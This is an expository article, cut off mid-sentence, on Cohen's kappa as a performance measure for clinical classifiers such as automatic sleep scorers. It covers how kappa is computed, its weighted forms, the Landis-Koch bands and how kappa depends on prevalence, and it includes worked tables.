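# Cohen's kappa as a performance measure for clinical classifiers

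## What is Cohen's kappa, and how is it computed for an automatic scorer?

Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how much two sets of category labels for the same cases agree beyond what would be expected by chance, given how often each set uses each label. It equals 1 when the labels match on every case and 0 when they match only as often as expected by chance. The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced it in 1960 to compare two human raters. Researchers now also use it to score software that marks seizures in brain recordings, grades disease in medical images or divides a night's sleep into stages.

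Automatic scorers are hard to evaluate because much of the material they label has no answer key. No blood test, for example, shows which stage of sleep a patient was in at a given moment. The only standard is the judgement of trained people, who disagree with one another, so a tester compares the program's labels with an expert's and reports how well they match. The simplest measure is the percentage of labels that match, but when one label is much more common than the rest, a program can reach a high percentage by giving that label to everything.

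Sleep scoring is a useful example because several experts have often scored the same nights. The patient sleeps wearing sensors that record brain waves, eye movements, muscle tone and other signals. A technologist then assigns each 30-second stretch of the recording, called an epoch, to one of five sleep stages: Wake, N1 (the lightest sleep), N2 (which fills much of a normal night), N3 (deep sleep) or REM (rapid-eye-movement sleep). This takes one to two hours per recording, according to *Benchmarking performance of an automatic polysomnography scoring system* (Choo, Mok and colleagues, 2023). In that study, the hospital's own technologists, an outside technologist and a commercial program scored the nights of 86 patients in Singapore, 87,531 epochs in all. The program took about 43 seconds per night. Because human scorers differ so much, Choo and colleagues thought it hard to say whose labels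 should count as the truth, so they used κ to compare the three sets of labels with one another.

### From two raters to an expert and a machine

Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999), in *Beyond kappa*, reject two early ways of measuring agreement between raters. Some researchers reported only the share of matching cases, which doesn't account for matches expected by chance. Others ran a chi-square test on the table of paired labels. But a chi-square statistic grows with any departure from independence, so two doctors who always gave opposite diagnoses would score as high as two who always agreed.

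In Cohen's set-up, two raters independently assign each subject to one of several unordered categories, which do not overlap and cover every case. Each rater may use each label any number of times. William Scott had published a similar index in 1955, but he assumed that both raters use the labels with the same frequencies.

Cohen's kappa was meant to check a labelling scheme. Artstein and Poesio reason in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that if two people following the same instructions consistently assign the same labels, they have probably understood the instructions in the same way. Neither person's labels are treated as the correct answer.

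Satellite mapping was one of the fields that began using κ to measure accuracy. In the early 1980s its specialists started reporting κ for computer-made land-cover maps, which, as Foody explains in *Explaining the unsuitability of the kappa coefficient*, assumes that the map and the ground reference can be treated as two independent raters. In the 1990s, Carletta's *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* urged computational linguists to use kappa, though still for human annotators. Machine-learning researchers then adopted it for classifiers, programs that assign each case to a class. Ben-David (2006), in *What's Wrong with Hit Ratio?*, tested two well-known learning models on three data sets, found a serious flaw in plain accuracy, and concluded that κ "should be mandatory in any scientific report about classifier accuracy". Ben-David (2008), in *Comparison of classification accuracy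 using Cohen’s Weighted Kappa*, proposed a weighted form for medical and military uses, where some errors are more serious than others. The standard packages scikit-learn and caret now include κ, as Delgado and Tibau (2019) note in *Why Cohen’s Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, which argues against this use.

Powers (2012), in *The Problem with Kappa*, sets out the resulting table, in which the real classes replace one rater's labels and the predictions replace the other's. Kappa is calculated the same way as for two raters, but one set of labels is now the reference standard, which the tester treats as correct, whether it comes from one expert, a panel or an independent diagnosis.

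### The calculation

Take a program that detects arousals, which are abrupt shifts in the sleeping brain's electrical activity that last at least three seconds. Suppose that an expert and the program each go through the same 1,000 epochs and mark the ones that contain an arousal. A confusion matrix counts the epochs by reference label and machine label:

| | Machine: arousal | Machine: none | Total |
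|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: arousal | 150 (true positives) | 50 (misses) | 200 |
| Expert: none | 50 (false alarms) | 750 (true negatives) | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of cases in the test set that have the condition, which in this table is 200 of 1,000, or 0.20. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that the machine flags, here 150 of 200, or 0.75. Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that the machine leaves unflagged, here 750 of 800, or 0.94.

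Observed agreement, p_o, is the share of cases that both sources label the same way. Here it is (150 + 750) / 1,000 = 0.90. When one source is a reference standard, p_o is also called accuracy.

Chance agreement, p_e, comes from the totals at the edges of the table. For each class, multiply the expert's share of that label by the machine's share, then add up the products:

p_e = (0.20 × 0.20) + (0.80 × 0.80) = 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68

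Kappa combines the two:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.22 / 0.32 = 0.69

The denominator is the possible agreement above chance, and the numerator is the agreement above chance that the two sources reached. Chance accounts for 680 matching epochs, which leaves 320. The detector and the expert matched on 900 epochs, which is 220 more than chance, or 220 of the possible 320.

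It helps to put the detector next to some programs that pay no attention to the recording at all:

| Detector | True positives | Misses | False alarms | True negatives | p_o | p_e | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The detector above | 150 | 50 | 50 | 750 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Flags a random 20% of epochs | 40 | 160 | 160 | 640 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Flags a random half of epochs | 100 | 100 | 400 | 400 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
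| Never flags anything | 0 | 200 | 0 | 800 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

The two random rows give average results. The detector that never flags anything misses every arousal, yet its accuracy is 0.80, only ten points below the working detector's. Its κ is 0, like that of the random flaggers. Of the metrics examined in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024), only κ and the Matthews correlation coefficient (the correlation between reference and machine labels) give every random labeller 0, however many classes there are.

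Pairs of human observers can also have the same percentage agreement but different κ values. The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a set of teaching notes, gives an invented example in which observer A says "Yes" to 20 of 100 cases. Observers B and C each match A on 80 cases, but C does so only by saying "No" every time. κ is 0.37 for A and B, and 0 for A and C.

Kappa is negative when the two sources agree less than chance predicts. Its minimum is −1, which occurs when they disagree on every case and each uses two labels equally often. Kappa is undefined when both sources use the same single label throughout. For example, if a recording contains no arousals and the machine flags none, p_e is 1 and the formula divides zero by zero.

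### What "chance" means here

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if the expert and the machine kept their label frequencies but assigned the labels independently of each other. If the machine's 200 "arousal" labels and 800 "none" labels were distributed at random over the 1,000 epochs, an average of 40 "arousal" labels would land on epochs that the expert marked, and 640 "none" labels would land on epochs that the expert left unmarked. Those 680 matches out of 1,000 epochs give the 0.68 in the formula.

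An index from 1954 called S computes chance agreement as if all labels were equally likely. With two labels, this is like two people tossing a coin for every epoch, who would agree on half of them however common arousals were. S for the arousal detector is therefore (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80, compared with a κ of 0.69. Artstein and Poesio object that anyone can raise S by adding categories that nobody uses. If the scoring form had three extra labels that neither the expert nor the machine ever chose, chance agreement under S would drop from one half to one fifth and S would rise to 0.88, even though no epoch's label had changed. κ would stay at 0.69, because an unused label adds nothing to κ's sum for chance agreement.

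Scott's π, like κ, estimates chance agreement from the observed label frequencies, but it pools them across the two sources, as if both had the same label distribution. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information and agree on 70. One labels 40 utterances as statements and the other labels 30. S is 0.40, π is 0.341 and κ is 0.348. When both sources use each label at the same rate, as in the arousal example, π and κ are identical.

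A p_e of 0.68 means that two labellers with the same label totals as the expert and the program would be expected to agree on 68% of the epochs if they labelled independently. It does not estimate how often anyone guessed. Because p_e depends only on the totals, it would be the same even if the expert were certain of every label and the program followed fixed rules. Artstein and Poesio note that the independence assumption has drawn much criticism. Since the totals enter the formula, κ also depends on how common the condition is.

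### Five stages, and one stage at a time

Nothing in the formula limits it to two classes. With five sleep stages, p_o is still the share of epochs on the diagonal of the table, and p_e is a sum of five products, one per stage. Here is an invented night of 1,000 epochs:

| Expert ↓ / Machine → | Wake | N1 | N2 | N3 | REM | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake | 180 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 200 |
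| N1 | 8 | 30 | 55 | 0 | 7 | 100 |
| N2 | 12 | 10 | 390 | 30 | 8 | 450 |
| N3 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 0 | 100 |
| REM | 0 | 5 | 15 | 0 | 130 | 150 |
| Total | 200 | 50 | 500 | 100 | 150 | 1,000 |

The diagonal adds up to 800, so p_o is 0.80. Chance agreement is

p_e = (0.20 × 0.20) + (0.10 × 0.05) + (0.45 × 0.50) + (0.10 × 0.10) + (0.15 × 0.15) = 0.30

and κ is 0.71. Three quarters of the chance term comes from N2 alone, because both sources use that label for about half the night.

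A single kappa for the whole night can hide poor performance on one stage, so researchers often compute a per-stage kappa as well. They do this by merging all the other stages into one class, which leaves a two-class table. For N1, the counts become 30 true positives, 70 misses, 20 false alarms and 880 true negatives. Observed agreement is 0.91, even though the program missed 70 of the expert's 100 N1 epochs. Chance agreement is 0.86, so the per-stage κ is only 0.36. The same procedure gives about 0.88 for Wake, 0.84 for REM, 0.67 for N3 and 0.66 for N2.

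The overall κ is a weighted average of these five values, in which each stage's weight is 1 minus its chance agreement. In this table N2 has 36% of the weight and N1 has 10%, so a program could get much better or worse at N1 with little effect on the overall κ. Agreement between real scorers also varies by stage. When Choo and colleagues compared the hospital's technologists with the outside technologist, κ was 0.847 for Wake, 0.824 for REM, 0.683 for N2, 0.633 for N3 and 0.399 for N1.

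Readers of a per-class kappa should check which definition was used. Foody gives a formula for a "conditional" kappa, common in satellite mapping, that starts from only the cases the software put in the class. In the table above, the software labeled 50 epochs N1 and the expert agreed on 30 of them, or 0.60. The expert scored 0.10 of the night as N1, so the conditional kappa is (0.60 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.56. The N1 kappa for this table is therefore 0.36 or 0.56, depending on the definition.

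κ also depends on the choice of classes. If the tester merges N1 and N2 into one category of light sleep, the 65 epochs on which the expert and the machine confused those two stages count as agreements. Observed agreement rises to 0.865 and chance agreement to 0.375, so κ rises from 0.71 to 0.78 with no change in the program. The University of York notes give an example with real ratings in which κ rose more. A general practitioner and a health visitor judged the physical health of 366 patients on a four-grade scale, and κ was 0.13. Merging "poor" with "fair" raised it to 0.19, and then merging "good" with "excellent" raised it to 0.31. Merging can also lower κ. When a question about coughing had the answers "yes", "no" and "don't know", κ fell from 0.41 to 0.39 after "no" and "don't know" were merged. A κ for four-class sleep staging is therefore not comparable with a κ for five-class staging.

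Testers must also choose whether to pool the epochs from all patients into one table and compute κ once, or compute κ for each patient and take the mean. For the two human scorers, Choo and colleagues got 0.702 from the pooled table and 0.673 from the mean over patients.

### Swapping the machine and the reference

κ is symmetric: if the expert and the machine trade places, so that the machine's labels become the reference, its value does not change. The diagonal of the table stays where it is, and each product in p_e is the same in either order. Sensitivity behaves differently. Suppose that the expert marks 240 epochs as arousals, the machine marks 160, and they have 150 in common. κ is 0.69. With the expert as reference, the machine has 90 misses and 10 false alarms, and its sensitivity is 0.63. With the machine as reference, the expert has 10 misses and 90 false alarms, and the expert's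 sensitivity is 0.94. κ is 0.69 both times, so a reader who has only κ cannot tell whether the program flags too few arousals or too many.

Cohen's formula takes two sets of labels. When three or more people score the same recordings, researchers often use Fleiss' kappa, which Joseph Fleiss published in 1971 and which is based on the share of rater pairs that agree on each case. Its chance term pools the label frequencies of all the raters, so for two raters it reduces to Scott's index, not Cohen's, as Artstein and Poesio, and also Powers, point out.

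## What counts as a good kappa?

The arousal detector in the worked example had a κ of 0.69. Many readers would judge that number by a scale from 1977, in which Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, named six ranges of κ:

| Agreement | Range of κ |
|---|---|
| Almost perfect | 0.81 to 1.00 |
| Substantial | 0.61 to 0.80 |
| Moderate | 0.41 to 0.60 |
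| Fair | 0.21 to 0.40 |
| Slight | 0.00 to 0.20 |
| Poor | Below 0.00 |

On this scale the detector's agreement with the expert is "substantial".

Landis and Koch gave no argument for where they drew the lines between categories, and called the divisions "clearly arbitrary". They were biostatisticians working out significance tests for studies in which several observers classify the same subjects, and they wanted consistent wording for their worked example. In it, a neurologist in Winnipeg and another in New Orleans read the same patients' records and sorted them into certain, probable, possible and doubtful cases of multiple sclerosis. The neurologists chose the same class for 64 of 149 Winnipeg patients and 33 of 69 New Orleans patients, with κ values of 0.21 and 0.30, both "fair". Landis and Koch offered the divisions as benchmarks for discussing this one data set. Even in this data set,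 the Winnipeg κ before rounding, 0.208, falls in the gap between "slight", which ends at 0.20, and "fair", which starts at 0.21.

The scale spread anyway. *Benchmarking Inter-Rater Reliability Coefficients*, a textbook chapter on interpreting such coefficients, describes it as one of the most widely used among practitioners. Its cut points also appear as working thresholds. *Fully-automated sleep staging* (2026), a validation of a sleep-staging program in people with Parkinson's disease and a related sleep disorder, uses a κ of 0.6 between the original scorer and the program as its cutoff for rescoring recordings, which is where Landis and Koch put the border between "moderate" and "substantial". The program's mean κ with the original scorer was 0.59, which is "moderate" on their scale and 0.02 short of "substantial".

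The textbook chapter's main criticism of the bands is that they ignore sample size. A κ of 0.50 counts as "moderate" on every published scale, but if it comes from two raters who sorted ten subjects into two categories, it is not statistically distinguishable from 0. In the chapter's simulations, the usual way of reading a scale labeled even some purely random ratings "excellent". The chapter instead proposes calculating the probability that the true κ lies in each band, adding these probabilities from the top band down, and stopping at the first band where the total passes 95%.

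The arousal detector's label depends on the size of its test set. A common approximation for the standard error of κ is √(p_o(1 − p_o)/n) / (1 − p_e), where n is the number of cases. With 1,000 epochs, the standard error is 0.03 and the probability that the true κ exceeds 0.60 is above 99%, so the detector is still rated "substantial". If a test of only 50 epochs had produced the same proportions, the standard error would be 0.13 and that probability would drop to about 75%, so the rating would be "moderate". The formula assumes that epochs are independent, but neighbouring epochs from one sleeper are correlated, so the real uncertainty is larger.

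A fixed scale also ignores how hard the labels are to assign. Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2021), in *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics*, recommend comparing any score with the variation among human raters. Trained sleep technologists reach a κ of only about 0.4 with one another on N1, so a "fair" κ on N1 is a much better result than a "fair" κ on Wake.

κ can also move from one band to another while the scorer's skill stays the same. A change in how common the condition is will do it, and so will four choices that developers and testers make.

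### How many cases the program flags

Suppose that an expert marks 200 of 1,000 epochs as arousals and a program marks 300. At best, the program's 300 epochs include all 200 of the expert's, and that still leaves 100 false alarms. Observed agreement is then 0.90 and chance agreement is

p_e = (0.20 × 0.30) + (0.80 × 0.70) = 0.62

so κ is 0.28 / 0.38 = 0.74. No arrangement of the 300 flags can do better, and "almost perfect" agreement is out of the program's reach.

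Reinke and colleagues give the general formula. For each class, take the smaller of the two sources' shares, and add these up to get the highest possible observed agreement, p_max. The maximum attainable kappa is then (p_max − p_e) / (1 − p_e). When the expert marks 20% of epochs, the ceiling depends on the program's share as follows:

| Program marks | Highest possible p_o | p_e | Highest possible κ |
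|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 20% | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| 30% | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

Many programs score each case and flag those that pass a threshold. A developer who wants to miss as few arousals as possible will set the threshold low, and the program will flag more epochs than the expert does. This mismatch lowers the maximum κ the program can reach, even though its ability to tell arousals from quiet sleep has not changed.

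The same limit applies to human scorers. In *Multicentre sleep‐stage scoring agreement in the Sleep Revolution project* (Nikkonen, Somaskandhan and colleagues, 2023), ten experienced scorers from seven sleep centres each scored the same 50 nights. One scorer found 987 minutes of N1 and another found 3,023, which are 4% and 12% of the total time. Even if the second scorer had marked every N1 epoch that the first one marked, their κ for N1 could not have exceeded 0.46.

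The ceiling helps explain a low κ, but a high ceiling does not by itself make a classifier good. Reinke and colleagues illustrate this with 100 images, 15 of which belong to the class of interest. One program flags 13 images, close to the true number, so it has a high ceiling of 0.92. A second program flags a number further from 15 and has a lower ceiling, but its accuracy and κ are both higher. Dividing κ by its ceiling would therefore be a poor correction. For example, it would give a perfect score of 1 to the program that marked 300 epochs and raised 100 false alarms.

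### Merged classes

Programs often have trouble separating N1 from N2, so developers often merge the two into "light sleep". Nikkonen and colleagues calculated the ten scorers' agreement both ways. They report observed agreement for the merged stages but no overall κ, which follows from the minutes that each scorer gave to each stage:

| | Five stages | N1 and N2 merged |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement between pairs of scorers | 79.1% | 83.7% |
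| Chance agreement | 27% | 33% |
| Fleiss' kappa, all stages | 0.714 | 0.755 |
| Fleiss' kappa, single stages | N1 0.406, N2 0.673 | Light sleep 0.696 |

Merging N1 and N2 raised κ by 0.04 for the same ten scorers and the same 50 nights because it removed the distinction they found hardest. All ten agreed on N1 in only 141 epochs, 4% of those that the majority called N1. Nikkonen and colleagues were unsure whether merging improves agreement on light sleep, because N2 makes up 43% of the epochs and N1 only 7%, so N2 may dominate the merged class. The merged κ also doesn't show whether a scorer can measure how much N1 a patient has.

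With three or more classes, there is almost always a pair whose merger raises κ and another whose merger lowers it. Warrens (2010) proved this in *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories* for any table with at least two different non-zero counts of disagreement. The effect of a merger depends on the number of times the raters confused the two classes, divided by the number expected by chance. Merging them raises κ if this ratio is higher than the same ratio for all disagreements together, and lowers κ if it is lower.

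Cohen's own 1960 example shows both effects. In 200 families, the father and the mother each chose one of three personality descriptions for their oldest child, and κ was 0.49. Merging types 2 and 3 raises it to 0.56, and merging types 1 and 2 lowers it to 0.31. The changes are larger in a table of occupational status for 3,500 British father-son pairs, where κ is 0.18 with five classes. Reducing the table to two classes can give a κ of 0.41 or −0.28, depending on which classes the tester merges. Warrens warns against redesigning a scale on statistical grounds alone, since the new scale may no longer measure what the old one did. A jump in κ after a merger is still useful because it points to two classes that the raters confuse.

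### One table for all patients or one for each

Suppose two scorers label epochs as sleep or wake on two nights of 1,000 epochs each. On night 1, each scorer calls 90% of epochs sleep, and they pick the epochs independently of one another. On night 2, each calls 10% of epochs sleep, again independently.

| | Both say sleep | They disagree | Both say wake | p_o | p_e | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
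| Night 1 | 810 | 180 | 10 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Night 2 | 10 | 180 | 810 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Both nights pooled | 820 | 360 | 820 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

The pooled κ is "substantial", even though the scorers agree no more than chance predicts on either night. Each scorer uses the two labels equally often in the pooled table, so chance agreement falls from 0.82 to 0.50 while observed agreement does not change. Both scorers correctly recognize which patient slept well, but a program could reach the same 0.64 by estimating each patient's total sleep and then assigning labels at random in that proportion. This may be useful to a clinic that only wants to sort good sleepers from bad ones. For a program meant to score epochs, the κ for each night is the relevant figure.

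Published sleep studies differ in whether they average κ over recordings or calculate it from pooled data. *Deep residual networks for automatic sleep stage classification of raw polysomnographic waveforms* (2018) computes κ for each recording and reports the mean and standard deviation, which were 0.771 and 0.086 for one configuration. *Fully-automated sleep staging* also reports a mean over recordings. The Sleep Revolution κ of 0.714 matches the value obtained when chance agreement is calculated from all 50 nights together. Choo and colleagues reported both versions for their two human scorers, and the pooled κ was 0.03 higher.

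Studies that use other measures must also choose between scoring each recording and scoring a whole data set. Many report the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged cases that are correct. *AnySleep* (2025) calculates F1 for each recording in one part of its evaluation and for a whole data set in another. Dei Rossi, Metaldi and colleagues (2025) report it for each recording in *SLEEPYLAND*. They also complain that the field has no standard protocol for training and testing, which makes comparisons between studies difficult and often unreliable.

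Calculating κ for each patient before averaging shows how much it varies. In the 2018 study, a night one standard deviation above the mean has a κ of 0.86 and a night two below it has a κ of 0.60, a difference that a single pooled figure would not show. The method works badly for rare events, though. If the expert finds no seizure in a recording and the program flags nothing, κ is undefined, and the tester has to drop the recording or make up a value for it. If the program raises any false alarms in that recording, κ is 0, whether there is one or hundreds.

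### Weights for ordered grades

Many clinical labels have an order, so calling a severe case moderate is a smaller mistake than calling it healthy. The original κ "treats all disagreements equally" (Cohen, 1968, *Weighted kappa*), but Cohen's weighted version gives partial credit for near misses.

Here is an invented test in which an expert and a program each sort 100 patients into three grades:

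| Expert ↓ / Program → | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 30 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| Moderate | 5 | 20 | 5 | 30 |
| Severe | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 35 | 40 | 25 | 100 |

An exact match gets a credit of 1, and the largest possible disagreement gets 0. If the grades are numbered from 1 to n, linear weights give a pair of grades i and j a credit of 1 − |i − j| / (n − 1), and quadratic weights give it 1 − (i − j)² / (n − 1)². On a three-grade scale, a one-grade disagreement gets 0.50 under linear weights and 0.75 under quadratic weights.

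The rest of the calculation works as before, with credits in place of plain matches. The program and the expert match on 70 patients and are one grade apart on the other 30. With the same label totals, independent labelling would match on 33.5% of patients, miss by one grade on 46% and miss by two grades on 20.5%. These figures give:

| Weights | Credit for a one-grade miss | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | κ |
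|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.700 | 0.335 | 0.55 |
| Linear | 0.50 | 0.850 | 0.565 | 0.66 |
| Quadratic | 0.75 | 0.925 | 0.680 | 0.77 |

The program is never off by two grades, whereas a random labeller often is, so a heavier penalty for such misses raises the program's κ. Warrens (2012), in *Cohen's quadratically weighted kappa is higher than linearly weighted kappa*, proved that the order in the last column always holds when every disagreement is between neighbouring grades. Real tables often come close to this pattern. In one of Warrens's examples, pairs of observers rated the handicap of 100 patients on a six-grade scale and gave the same grade to 65 of them. The unweighted κ is 0.56, the linear κ is 0.78 and the quadratic κ is 0.91, so the choice of weights moves the result from "moderate" to "almost perfect".

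Quadratic weights have a statistical justification, which is their link to the intraclass correlation. That is a reliability measure for numerical readings, such as two nurses' measurements of the same patients' blood pressure. It estimates the share of the variation in the readings that comes from real differences between patients, as opposed to differences between raters and random error. Joseph Fleiss and Cohen showed in 1973 that the quadratic κ amounts to an intraclass correlation. The connection is easiest to see with the grades written as the numbers 1, 2 and 3:

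quadratic κ = 2 × covariance / (variance of A + variance of B + squared difference of the means)

In the invented test, the expert's and the program's grades each have a mean of 1.9. Their variances are 0.69 and 0.59 and their covariance is 0.49, so the quadratic κ is 0.98 / 1.28 = 0.77. The ordinary correlation coefficient between the two sets of grades is also 0.77.

The quadratic κ measures how closely two sets of grades rise and fall together. If the patients range from healthy to very ill, a one-grade disagreement is small compared with the differences between patients, so the quadratic κ can be high even if the two sources often choose different grades.

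In some tables it does not respond to exact agreement at all. Warrens (2012), in *Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa*, takes a three-grade table and adds patients whom both raters place in the middle grade. Nothing else in the table changes:

| Patients both raters place in the middle grade | Exact agreement | Unweighted κ | Linear κ | Quadratic κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
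| 0 of 29 | 45% | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 21 of 50 | 68% | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 71 of 100 | 84% | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

The added patients shrink the observed and expected squared distances in the same proportion, so the quadratic κ doesn't change. This is exactly true only when the number of grades is odd and one rater uses the scale symmetrically, with as many patients in the top grade as in the bottom one. Screening programmes seldom meet that condition because most people screened are healthy. But Warrens also points to earlier work in which the quadratic κ tended to rise with the number of grades and could be high when exact agreement was low. Warrens recommends linear weights for anyone who wants a single number for ordered grades.

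The label also depends on the weighting in the data that Landis and Koch used to introduce their bands. Neighbouring classes on the neurologists' four-class scale, such as "certain" and "probable", are easy to confuse, and the neurologists agreed exactly on only 48% of the 69 New Orleans patients. For these patients, κ is 0.30 without weights ("fair"), 0.48 with linear weights ("moderate") and 0.63 with quadratic weights ("substantial").

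### Retinal photographs and prostate biopsies

Quadratic weights are the usual choice for grading retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to blood vessels in the retina. The international scale has five grades: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative. Under quadratic weights, grading a proliferative case as "none" counts 16 times as much as a one-grade error. The competition site Kaggle used quadratic κ to rank the programs in its 2015 retinopathy-grading contest.

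US regulators have cleared retinopathy programs for use without a specialist, starting with IDx-DR in 2018. These programs give yes-or-no results, and their trials report sensitivity and specificity.

Pathologists grade prostate cancer by examining thin cores of tissue to see how far the glands have lost their normal structure. This is called Gleason grading, and the cancers are sorted into five grade groups. *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer* (Bulten, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022) describes the PANDA challenge, which was the largest competition in the field. The organizers ran a selection of the submitted programs on unseen biopsies from other sites and measured their agreement with expert pathologists by quadratic κ.

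With benign tissue as a sixth class, a one-grade error in this test gets a credit of 0.96. That is generous, because one grade can change the treatment. Doctors often only monitor a cancer in group 1 but treat one in group 2.

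## Why does kappa fall when the condition is rare?

Suppose a program flags 90% of the people who have a disease and leaves 90% of the others unflagged. If half the people tested have the disease, the program's κ is 0.80. If 1% have it, κ is 0.14. On Landis and Koch's scale, the program's rating falls from "substantial" to "slight", although its accuracy is 90% in both cases and it distinguishes people with the disease from those without it equally well.

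### Kappa from prevalence, sensitivity and specificity

Let π be the prevalence (not Scott's index, which has the same letter), Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, and assume that the reference labels are correct. The program flags a share q of all cases:

q = πSe + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)

The term πSe is the true detections, and (1 − π)(1 − Sp) is the false alarms.

The reference and the program both say "ill" in a share πSe of cases. If the program scattered the same number of flags at random, they would both say "ill" in a share πq. The difference is π(Se − q), and substituting for q turns it into π(1 − π)(Se + Sp − 1). Agreement on healthy people exceeds chance by the same amount, because every extra flag that lands on an ill person is one that does not land on a healthy person. The agreement above chance is therefore

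p_o − p_e = 2π(1 − π)(Se + Sp − 1)

The denominator of κ, 1 − p_e, is the disagreement expected by chance. It has two parts: ill people whom a random labeller would miss, π(1 − q), and healthy people whom it would flag, (1 − π)q. Dividing gives

κ = 2π(1 − π)(Se + Sp − 1) / [π(1 − q) + (1 − π)q]

The factor Se + Sp − 1 measures how well the program separates the two groups. It is 0 for a program that flags ill and healthy people equally often, and 1 for a perfect program. Holzmann and Klar (2024) point out in *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* that sensitivity can be calculated from the ill people alone and specificity from the healthy people alone. This factor therefore does not depend on prevalence. The factor 2π(1 − π) is the probability that two people picked at random differ in their true condition. It is 0.50 when half are ill and 0.02 when one in a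 hundred is.

For the arousal detector in the first example, π is 0.20, Se is 0.75, Sp is 0.9375 and q is 0.20. The formula gives 0.22 / 0.32 = 0.69, as before.

This is what happens to the program with Se = Sp = 0.90 as the disease becomes rarer:

| Prevalence | True detections per 10,000 people | False alarms per 10,000 people | p_o | p_e | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
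| 20% | 1,800 | 800 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| 5% | 450 | 950 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 999 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.02 |

### False alarms outnumber true detections

At 50% prevalence the program makes nine true detections for every false alarm. At 10% the two are equal, and at 1% there are eleven false alarms for every true detection. The program's error rate among healthy people stays the same, but healthy people make up more of those tested as the condition gets rarer, so a larger share of its detections are false.

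Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by π(1 − π) makes the effect on κ easier to see:

κ = 2(Se + Sp − 1) / [Se + Sp + (1 − Se) × π/(1 − π) + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)/π]

Prevalence now appears only in the last two terms of the denominator. The term with 1 − Se is the number of missed cases per healthy person, which is tiny when the disease is rare. The term with 1 − Sp is the number of false alarms per ill person, which for the program in the table is 0.1 at 50% prevalence, 0.9 at 10% and 9.9 at 1%. As prevalence drops from 50% to 1%, the numerator stays at 1.6 while the denominator grows from 2.0 to 11.7.

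At 1% prevalence, then, κ depends almost entirely on specificity. Raising the program's sensitivity from 0.90 to 1.00 lifts κ only from 0.14 to 0.15, while raising its specificity from 0.90 to 0.99 lifts κ to 0.62. To get back to the 0.80 from the balanced test, the program would need a specificity of about 0.9965, or one false alarm for every 290 healthy people. Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens (2015) warn in *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies* that for a rare disease κ is almost uninformative about sensitivity, and that once one class exceeds about 95% of the sample, κ responds mostly to prevalence.

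Changing the program's threshold does not stop κ from falling. Holzmann and Klar fitted a model to loan records in which 6.7% of borrowers had defaulted, and chose the threshold that gave the highest κ, 0.26. At that threshold, the model found 29% of the defaulters. They then discarded most of the defaulters, so that the rest made up only 1.4% of the records, and chose the best threshold again. This time κ was 0.11, and the model found 12% of the defaulters. Because non-defaulters now outnumbered defaulters by much more, the highest κ came from a stricter threshold, which flagged fewer people and missed a larger share of the defaulters.

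κ also falls when a condition is very common, because then the misses outnumber the true negatives. With Se = Sp = 0.90, it is 0.14 at 99% prevalence, just as at 1%. The peak lies at 50% only if sensitivity and specificity are equal. A program with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95 has its highest κ, 0.69, at a prevalence of 29%. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) reports the same general shape for trained classifiers tested at many prevalences: κ was highest when the classes were balanced and fell towards both extremes, while accuracy did the opposite.

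All of this assumes a faultless reference. If the reference is one human expert, whose labels also contain errors, κ is lower and falls faster. For two raters with the same sensitivity and specificity, whose errors are independent of each other, it is

κ = π(1 − π)(Se + Sp − 1)² / [q(1 − q)]

If two raters each have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 and make errors independently, the κ between them is 0.64 at 50% prevalence, 0.39 at 10% and 0.07 at 1%. Erdmann and colleagues give the example of two raters who are each right 95% of the time for both ill and healthy people. At 1% prevalence, their κ is 0.14.

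### Two paradoxes

In 1990 Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two ways κ behaves unexpectedly when two raters give yes-or-no answers. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) illustrates both with tables of 100 cases.

One paradox is that κ can be low although agreement is high. In both halves of this table, raters A and B agree on 85 cases out of 100:

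| | Balanced: B yes | Balanced: B no | Lopsided: B yes | Lopsided: B no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A yes | 40 | 9 | 80 | 10 |
| A no | 6 | 45 | 5 | 5 |

In the balanced case, each rater says "yes" about half the time, chance agreement is 0.50 and κ is 0.70. In the lopsided case, A says "yes" to 90 cases and B to 85. Chance agreement is

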